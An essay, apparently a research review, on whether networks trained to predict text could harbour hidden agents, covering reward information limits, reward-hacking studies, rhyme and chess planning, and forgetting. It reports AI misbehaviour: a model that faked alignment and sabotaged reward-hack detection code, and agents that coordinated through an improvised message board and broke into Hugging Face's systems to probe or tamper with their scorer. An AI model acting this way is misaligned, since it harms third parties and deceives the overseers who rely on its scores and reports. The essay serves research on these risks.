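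*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that language-model datasets usually have a loss of around 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token. At that rate, the written solution contains up to about 1,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong reward contains at most 1 bit. The reward contains about 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and none if it never succeeds.

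The limit of 1 bit follows from the form of the update. The model's answer determines the direction of the update, up to sign, and the scoring rule affects the update only through the advantage. The update therefore can't contain more information about the scoring rule than the advantage does.

In one of the company's experiments, a model trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million adjustable parameters learned as well as the full model, which has 8 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, which gives at most 5.3 million bits of reward. If text provides 1 bit per token, 5.3 million tokens would provide the same amount, and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

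These are upper limits, and the one for text is probably the looser of the two. It measures the information a network would need to memorise the data, which is more than it needs to predict new text. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token of its training data, so a network could plausibly absorb roughly that much information per token. Thinking Machines says that the limit of 1 bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. A learner that also predicts what it will observe could extract much more from each episode.

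A few bits of information from a reward can still change behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning sometimes brings strong gains within ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. The essay suggests an explanation it calls speculative, that all of the reward's information concerns success at the task, while most of the information in text concerns something else. It also notes that a small change in a large model's parameters can produce a large change in behaviour.

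Sparse reward supplies little information, but that is not very reassuring about inner agents. In the hypothetical case where 20 bits of inserted code turn a harmless program into a treacherous one, 320,000 bits is 16,000 times as much as the change needs. Also, if pretraining has built a planner without connecting it to the network's own choices, reinforcement learning can add the connection whenever planning raises the score.

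### Behaviour that earns the same reward

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task that shows how much freedom a reward can leave a network. The network sees a picture of a handwritten digit and indicates whether it is even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Training by prediction requires labels, which determine how often the network should give each digit. A reward for correctness depends only on parity, so a network that answers 8 for every even digit still receives the full reward on those pictures.

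If the reward depends only on the final number, a 1,000-token solution leaves far more freedom than per-token prediction does. If 100 of its words each have a synonym that doesn't affect that number, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, versions of the solution with the same reward. The hypothetical agent that promotes a company had to limit its praise to rare inputs in pretraining, but here it can mention the company in every solution without losing reward.

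Per-token prediction loss determines nearly all of an agent's outputs on common inputs, although, like a sparse reward, it doesn't determine the agent's goal. Under a sparse reward, agents with different goals can behave differently on every input and still earn the same score.

Sometimes the difference appears only after training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

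The reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. In another of their examples, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A predictor trained on fixed text can't do this, because it can't change the next token or mislead a judge about what it was.

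The comparison shows how much more an agent can do under a sparse reward than under a per-token prediction loss before training corrects it. It doesn't rule out agents in networks trained only to predict, and Ngo and colleagues leave open the possibility that goals arise in those networks too, partly because they learn to imitate people who have goals.

### Reward hacking in large models

The clearest experimental evidence is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either invented documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

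The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

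In a variation of the experiment, the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same in both cases, yet the model generalised very differently, as can happen when many goals fit one reward. Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats worked, the study shows what such training can do but gives little evidence of how often it does so.

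An incident in July 2026 is less controlled evidence of what a reward-trained agent may pursue. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside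 the scope of their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to find out how to trick or tamper with the scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not raise their score. They were trying to meet the criteria they imagined, so they kept going long after the actual scorer would have passed them.

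METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. The link is plausible, but nobody can say how much this contributed without a comparison model that was never rewarded for cheating.

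The desire for a high score also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and written reasoning may not reveal every motive. Still, these agents pursued a goal close to the one that training rewards, rather than hiding an unrelated goal and waiting for a rare trigger. They did so openly enough for investigators to read about it.

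### Staying close to the pretrained model

Many behaviours can satisfy a sparse reward, but in 2025 experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, training on such a reward did not make models drift far from the predictors they started as. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning did much less damage to the models' other abilities, even though the researchers added no penalty for drifting.

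Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already tends to give. Each update makes the successful answers more likely, which shifts the model's probabilities only slightly. Training on example answers from elsewhere can shift them much further. The divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in the digit task and 71% in the language-model experiments. They also prove that, under simplified conditions, policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge on the successful behaviour closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical form, which may not hold for real networks.

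In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would require the smallest change to the model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. A dense loss moves the model towards whatever labels the developers choose, so it doesn't inherently move the model far.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They also tested whether a penalty for drifting from the initial model explained the result. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

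The penalty is still useful for seeing how reward and prediction interact. It subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, and Chen and colleagues give the formula for the best behaviour under the combined objective:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Reinforcement learning preserves the relative probabilities of two answers with the same reward. If the pretrained model would promote the company in one right answer per million, reinforcement learning does not reward it for doing so more often. Even among 10^30 equally good solutions, the model's existing tendencies therefore determine which ones it produces.

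A higher reward can overcome those habits. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which multiplies the odds of an answer with a reward of 1 over an answer with a reward of 0 by e^20, or about 485 million. Suppose the pretrained model would cheat in a certain way once in 485 million attempts, and no other answer earns the reward. The best behaviour under the penalty is then to cheat half the time. If an honest answer also earns the reward and starts out far more likely, cheating stays rare. On an impossible task, no honest answer earns the reward, so including such tasks in training is risky if cheating on them can succeed. The model would still have to produce the cheat by chance before training could reinforce it.

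Keeping a model close to its pretrained version preserves its good habits, but also any bad ones that don't affect the reward. If the pretrained model already contains an agent that departs on a trigger, the behaviour that a drift penalty preserves includes those departures. If reinforcement learning damages unused abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, it may also do less to erode an agent that never acts.

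The experiments can't show whether a rare departure would survive or whether a new one would appear, because they measure average performance on benchmarks and average divergence on the new task. A change on one prompt in a billion hardly affects an average divergence, just as it hardly affects an average loss.

### The constraint after pretraining

Once developers stop training on general text, training no longer computes log loss on it. A departure on an ordinary book review then produces no correction unless it also lowers the reward or increases a drift penalty. The model inherits the predictor's accuracy, but log loss no longer maintains it. Developers could restore some of this pressure by mixing general text into post-training, but that would only penalise departures in predicting that text, not in the answers the model writes for users.

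Supervised fine-tuning also uses a log loss, but on a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining. Within that range, an inner agent has to predict the example answers, whether those came from people or from another model. Training on them can correct a departure that the pretrained model made in similar conversations, but not one in a kind of conversation that the examples leave out.

The definition of a departure is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, because there is no actual next token to compare an answer with. Developers can compare the answer with what the pretrained model would have written, but they train the model because they want its answers to change. A large difference can come from either a useful new skill or a new form of cheating.

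A drift penalty supplies a standard at every token, but the standard is the earlier model's output, not the real world. It also applies only to the prompts that developers include in post-training and the answers that the model writes to them. Even there, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas pretraining has no separate reward to offset the higher loss from a departure. At β = 0.05, producing a token that the earlier model would have written once in a thousand times lowers the reward by about 0.35 points, so reinforcement learning favors the departure if it raises the score by more than that.

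Post-training also has an advantage over pretraining, because it can include situations that text rarely or never describes in the right form. When an agent works with live tools, training can penalise misbehaviour that no passage of text would have revealed. This helps only if the scoring detects the misbehaviour, and a scoring error will instead reward the agent for continuing.

Further training can also weaken the habits that post-training instils. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models lost safety and helpfulness as later training on school maths problems moved them further from their starting point, though larger models lost less. A model may go through several rounds of training in which nobody rewards or penalises the behaviour that mattered in an earlier round.

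If an input appears in none of these rounds, the model never has to answer it, so dense and sparse losses both give zero bits of information about the model's answer, instead of 1,000 bits and 1 bit.

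## Planning and goals found inside trained predictors

The argument about rare departures holds only if a predictor can contain an agent. A scheming agent would need the internal search and objective that make a network an optimizer, as well as a model of what its outputs lead to and a goal that stays the same from one text to the next. Researchers have found some of these parts inside trained networks, mostly ones that write couplets or play chess.

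### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this by improvising, writing any plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. To find out, the researchers traced the choice of "rabbit" in three steps:

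1. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word.
2. Starting from the output "rabbit", they worked backwards to the features that had raised its probability, and then to the features behind those.
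3. The replacement is an imperfect copy, so they suppressed or boosted the same features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written a word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the middle of the line as well, so that it led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they also boosted the feature for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

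This shows planning on a small scale, with more than one candidate, a chosen target and words that lead towards it, but it doesn't show a lasting goal. The "green" feature that the researchers injected is active wherever the word "green" appears, so it seems to represent a word that the model can use as a target for one line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and they say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku had also been through post-training, so the result alone can't show what training on prediction produces.

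### Rhymes in base models

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using both the base and post-trained versions where both existed. They took the network's average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at a single token of a new poem. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered the rhyme in every model.

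That could happen without a plan. The change may make the network treat the first line as if it ended in a different sound, and the network can look back at that sound when it reaches the end of the second line. An effect at the newline is better evidence of a plan, because a newline has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They found it in the base versions too, so pretraining seems to be enough to produce it.

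*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished what a network stores from what it uses. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the coming rhyme word from the network's internal state at the newline. This worked in the largest models of all three families they tested. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost none did, because those models kept using the last word of the first line rather than the information stored at the newline. Size can't fully explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

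*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the newline in much smaller base models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Boosting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the whole internal state at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation of it.

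Researchers also disagree about how much the wording of a line prepares for its rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording must have favoured it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steered Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme, and the larger ones produced it about 40% of the time. However, they produced it as often after their original wording as after the steered wording. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, because Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which could produce the rhyme whatever the wording, while Maar and colleagues gave the model only the wording.

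### Why prediction rewards this planning

Hanna and Ameisen found a simpler kind of planning in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. Features for "accountant" are active before the model produces the article, and they help raise the probability of "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose the correct article.

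Log loss explains why training would produce this planning. Suppose a predictor that doesn't represent the coming noun gives "an" a probability of 0.1 and "a" 0.9. When "an" comes next, its loss is 2.30 nats. A predictor that already represents "accountant" might give "an" 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats and a saving of about 2.2 nats on one token. When "a" comes next, planning can save at most 0.11 nats. This fits the experiments, in which switching off the planning features did harm only where the right article was "an".

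The person who wrote "an accountant" had the noun in mind when writing "an", so the predictor lowers its loss by inferring that noun. Planning a rhyme lowers the loss in the same way if the poets in the training text planned theirs. Such planning is part of predicting the text, as is the planning of a simulated character. An inner agent's departures from prediction would have to come from something else.

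Hanna and Ameisen also suggest a reason why pretraining might produce little planning. If the network fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the network never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from whatever it wrote, so it may face more pressure to plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess gives a clearer case of a network that works out consequences. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an external search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. From a single position, the network assigns each legal move a probability, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

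The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, so simple rules of thumb would probably not be enough to solve them. The network keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. They replaced these states, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct move.

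The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its state in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square that differed in the altered position and the one where the immediate move lands. A simple probe could also identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025) later found, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines of play, though this varied greatly by position.

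*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's network is trained as a predictor. An external search examines each position and counts how often it visits each move, and the network learns by log loss to predict each move's share of the visits. If the search spends 800 of 1,000 visits on one move, the target for that move is 0.8. A second output learns to predict the result of the game. The network therefore learns to look ahead by predicting a process that looks ahead and tries to win. Leela networks also guide the search that produces the training games, so they influence the data, which a text predictor trained on a fixed collection of documents can't do.

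The experiments show that the predictors model consequences and, to some extent, compare alternatives, but not that they have a goal that differs from the training target, since the target rewards strong moves.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 hard puzzles in which some intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output was a different one. In 97% of these cases, the network's second output still rated the position after the correct move as the better one. The search would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the network gave a bad prediction in an unusual position after working out a good one. Someone looking for an inner agent's departures could easily mistake this error for one.

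The cause seems to be a bias toward safe moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The bias helps in most positions, but it had overridden the look-ahead in positions where the safe move was wrong. A network can evidently compute one answer and output another on rare inputs without any agent being responsible.

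### Optimization within the context

Language models, most of which are transformers, can pick up a pattern from their input text without any change to their parameters. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) hypothesizes that transformers do this by building a small temporary model of the sequence as they read it and improving that model by gradient descent, within their ordinary computation.

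A temporary model of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 might predict that each number is φ times the one before. If φ starts at 0 and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the slope of the loss is −(2×1 + 4×2 + 8×4), or −42. Subtracting 1/21 of the slope moves φ from 0 to 2, and the model then predicts 16 as the next number. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can do this kind of optimization when the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

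They call the procedure mesa-optimization, and it partly matches Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition because it has an objective and a method for improving on it. But the objective is to reduce prediction error on the current sequence, which is very nearly the training objective. The procedure adjusts the parameters of a temporary model that lasts only until the sequence ends, and it doesn't choose outputs for their effects on anything.

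Jenner and colleagues object more generally that studies of this type use networks that researchers trained for the purpose, in simple domains where a single simple algorithm solves the task. A large language model has many other ways to lower its loss, so a proof that a transformer could run gradient descent internally falls short of evidence that a language model does.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

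If pretraining tended to produce inner agents, base models might show signs of strategy before anyone trained them to be assistants, but recent comparisons measure simpler things than strategy.

Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models rhyme better than their base versions and generally score higher on measures of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that, from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". The post-trained models were much better at choosing "is" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises. Post-training doesn't seem to have added a general planner.

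*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well base and post-trained models predict human behaviour. Base models did better in almost every direct comparison, but the average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 depending on the type of post-training. With each generation of Qwen models, the base versions matched people more closely, and the gap between them and their post-trained versions grew.

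These results fit simulated characters better than an inner agent. A base model that predicts people well is doing what it was trained to do, and post-training then moves it towards one particular character, the assistant. An inner agent should also pursue the same goal in every text, whereas the planned word in a couplet depends on the couplet. However, none of the three comparisons tests a base model and its post-trained version in a situation where deception or a long-term plan would benefit the model, so they provide little evidence about an agent that behaves strategically only when it has something to gain.

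### The missing case

None of these studies reports an inner agent with its own goal in a network trained only to predict. This is weak evidence that such agents don't exist, because the experiments on planning and optimization concern rhymes, grammar, chess moves and number sequences, where a hidden goal would be unlikely to show.

Another limitation of the tracing method is that it works backward from an output to its causes. An agent that leaves the best prediction unchanged until its trigger appears contributes almost nothing to the output before then, so there is almost nothing to trace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from broader actions, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, to find a hidden goal that no single token reveals. Even then, researchers would need an input on which the goal had changed the model's behavior.

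## Experiments on abilities that training stops using

Nobody has an idle inner agent to experiment on, but researchers can teach a network an ordinary ability, stop training it on that ability, and measure how much remains. These experiments give a rough idea of how fast unused abilities erode. They have also found many cases where a network still had an ability it seemed to have lost.

### Catastrophic forgetting

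When a network learns a new task, it often gets much worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes one standard measure of it, the drop from the network's best score on an old task to its final score after later training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a Qwen3 language model's score on school maths problems fell by 32.5 percentage points, to 44.1%, while it trained on medical questions.

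Small networks can lose all the abilities that training stops using. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely. When they repeated the experiment but had the model generate examples of its old tasks before each new one, and mixed those into the training data, it forgot nothing. The model evidently had room for all four tasks, and lost the earlier ones only because the loss no longer depended on them.

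Abilities tend to be lost quickly at first and more slowly later, according to the studies that *FOREVER* (2026) reviews. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found the most forgetting when the old and new tasks were moderately similar, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 study with the same result. A plausible reason is that a model can reuse its old solution for a nearly identical task and can learn an unrelated one without changing the old features, but a moderately similar task requires it to use the same features differently.

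### Ungrokking

A network can also lose an ability without learning anything new. The clearest case is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A small network trained on some of the 12,769 possible problems first memorises those answers and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it often learns a general rule and gets them all right, which researchers call grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that compute the answer. One memorises and the other applies the rule, and both fit the training data perfectly. Greater confidence still lowers the log loss a little, but it requires larger parameters, and weight decay keeps shrinking them. Training therefore eventually favours the circuit that reaches a given confidence with smaller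 parameters.

The rule requires the same parameter size however many sums the network trains on, but memorising requires more with each additional sum. Suppose that the rule requires 100 units of parameter size and memorising requires one unit for every ten sums. Memorising then requires less than the rule below 1,000 sums and more above that.

Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network would stop using the rule if they took away enough of its training data. They trained networks on all the sums and then continued training them on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. As they had also predicted, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

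This is the nearest experimental parallel to Cohen and Hutter's argument that training would replace an idle agent with a constant. The rule made no errors on the subset, but training still replaced it with a more efficient mechanism that gave the same answers there.

But these networks were trained with far more weight decay than a language model is. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that under AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, old updates fade over a timescale of roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Varma and colleagues' main settings were a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, which give a timescale of 1,000 updates. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 the timescale is 100,000 updates. The ungrokking runs on other arithmetic tasks lasted 100,000 updates, or 100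 timescales at the main settings, while a language model's run of 350,000 updates lasts 3.5 timescales. Weaker decay may eventually have the same effect, but pretraining could finish long before then.

A circuit also seems to need fewer examples to persist than to form. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach about 70% accuracy, while networks that already had the rule kept about that accuracy with only 800–1,000. An agent might similarly persist under conditions in which it would never have formed.

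Weight decay can't be the whole explanation either. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned the rule without weight decay, while their parameters grew. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that lost the rule after about ten million steps on their original data. The competition between circuits doesn't predict this loss.

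### Facts that appear once or ten times

Memorising sums is very different from pretraining on text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 updates apart. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary text for another 1,500 updates.

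Each appearance raised the log probability of the invented facts, and the gain began to fade soon afterwards. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. For sentences that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen word for word midway through pretraining, every tenfold increase in updates removed about a quarter of the original gain. On that line, 30% of the gain is left after 1,500 updates and none after about 25,000, or 105 billion tokens. The last figure is an extrapolation to nearly 17 times the length of the experiment. Across the other conditions for this model, the estimated point at which the gain disappears ranges from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens.

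The ordinary text presumably never contradicted the facts about Zorgon, and weight decay was too slow to erase them. At the model's learning rate and the typical weight decay of 0.1, 1,500 updates would shrink a parameter by less than 4% through weight decay. Most of the fading must therefore have come from training on other text, which changed parameters that the facts also depended on.

How fast the model forgot depended heavily on the training conditions. It forgot more slowly late in pretraining, but only because the learning rate was lower by then. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the extrapolated zero point came dozens of times sooner. Facts the model had seen in ten different wordings generally faded more slowly than facts repeated word for word.

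Looking only at the finished model can hide this fading. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the traces of documents that OLMo 2 models had seen once. At the end of training, early documents were about as detectable as late ones. But when the researchers followed the traces through training, they found that the share of the peak that survived ranged from 21% for early documents to 82% for late ones. The early documents must therefore have left traces about four times as large at first, when the learning rate was higher.

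The corrections that training makes to an agent can also fade. A trigger that appears ten times in a run as long as Chinchilla's comes once every 140 billion tokens. If the correction after each departure faded like the invented facts, more than four-fifths of it would probably be gone before the next departure, based on the lines fitted to the 7-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues think a model can't learn a fact at all if the interval between its appearances is too long, and corrections might have a similar limit. Erosion could then help preserve an agent that departs very rarely, even though it could also wear down an agent that never departs.

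### Abilities that only seem to be gone

A network whose score on a task falls may still have the underlying ability. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's knowledge from how well the model applies it to a given task, and attributes much apparent forgetting to a decline in the second.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this in small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. One network could count the occurrences of one letter in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on strings where the two counts always differed by the same amount. A network can do this by counting the old letter and adding the difference.

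They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of this kind, which they call a wrapper, and rarely alters the ability beneath. They could often restore the old behaviour by removing a few weights or neurons, and a few gradient steps on a task that needed the old ability also revived it. They report supporting results for language models trained on simple children's stories. Their fine-tuning uses a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than pretraining, which probably helps the old abilities survive.

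Forgetting can partly reverse itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. For each attribute, such as hometown, the first group's answers came from the first half of a list of possible answers, and the second group's came from the second half. The researchers then trained the network only on new people, whose answers all came from the second half. Its recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned although none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

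The network represents all questions about hometowns in similar ways, so learning the new answers shifted its internal states for every such question towards cities in the second half of the list. The old facts were still distinct, but cities in the wrong half now scored higher than those in the right half. Once the network had learned the new people individually, this shared shift interfered, and training partly undid it. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the network's output scores, the collapse disappeared. A slow decline remained, because small changes specific to each fact kept building up.

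The researchers found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts followed a pattern, as when a car's maker can be guessed from its name, the old facts never came back by themselves and appeared to be lost for good. The researchers still restored most of them by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. They studied only one pretrained model.

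Deliberate attempts to remove information from a network often leave it recoverable. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 methods for making image classifiers unlearn selected information. After applying most of these methods, they could still restore the information from the network's internal representations. *Position* (2026) defends a stricter test, which compares the network with one that never trained on the data. However, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) identifies cases where no adjustment to an output's bias restores a suppressed feature, and shows how training on other outputs can weaken the feature itself.

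### Contradicted or merely unused

Training often suppresses a contradicted ability instead of removing it, because suppression is the quickest way to lower the loss. A small change can disconnect the ability from the output, and once the errors stop, they no longer provide a gradient to remove the rest. An ability that is merely unused produces no errors to correct, but it can still degrade through changes to shared parameters, as the invented facts did, or through weight decay.

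Experiments on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input, come close to the case of an ability that training has stopped using. Some networks acquire this ability and later lose it as they memorise the answers instead. In a minimal model from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), better memorisation shrinks the gradient that supports in-context learning. The ability fades only if weight decay is stronger than the remaining gradient, and without weight decay it doesn't fade at all.

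Weight decay can also help preserve an ability if it is applied more strongly to the weights of a competing mechanism. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning lasted longer when the researchers applied weight decay only to the layers that store memorised answers, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers.

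The form of weight decay also affects how quickly unused parameters shrink. AdamW applies the decay directly to the parameters, while an older method adds it to the gradient before Adam rescales the gradient. If a parameter has no other gradient, the rescaling enlarges even a small decay, and the parameter moves towards zero by almost the full learning rate at each update. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a parameter of 0.02 would reach zero in about 200 updates, far sooner than AdamW would halve it. In a language model with 30 million parameters, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found 24% of the units in certain layers nearly unused with the older method, compared with 0.9% with AdamW.

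Spare capacity also affects how much a network overwrites. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, provided that training penalized changes to its old predictions. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. An idle agent should therefore last longer in a large network with spare capacity than in a small one trained close to its limit.

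### What this implies for an idle agent

An agent that predicts faithfully until its trigger appears is more like an ability that training doesn't use than one that training contradicts, because no training example penalizes it. If forecasting keeps its planner working, the parts that could erode are its goal and the condition for acting on it. These may barely change if they depend on units that ordinary text hardly ever activates, because the weights of such units stagnate, as *SingularClip* (2026) explains. If they share parameters with the rest of the network, they could fade as the facts about Zorgon did.

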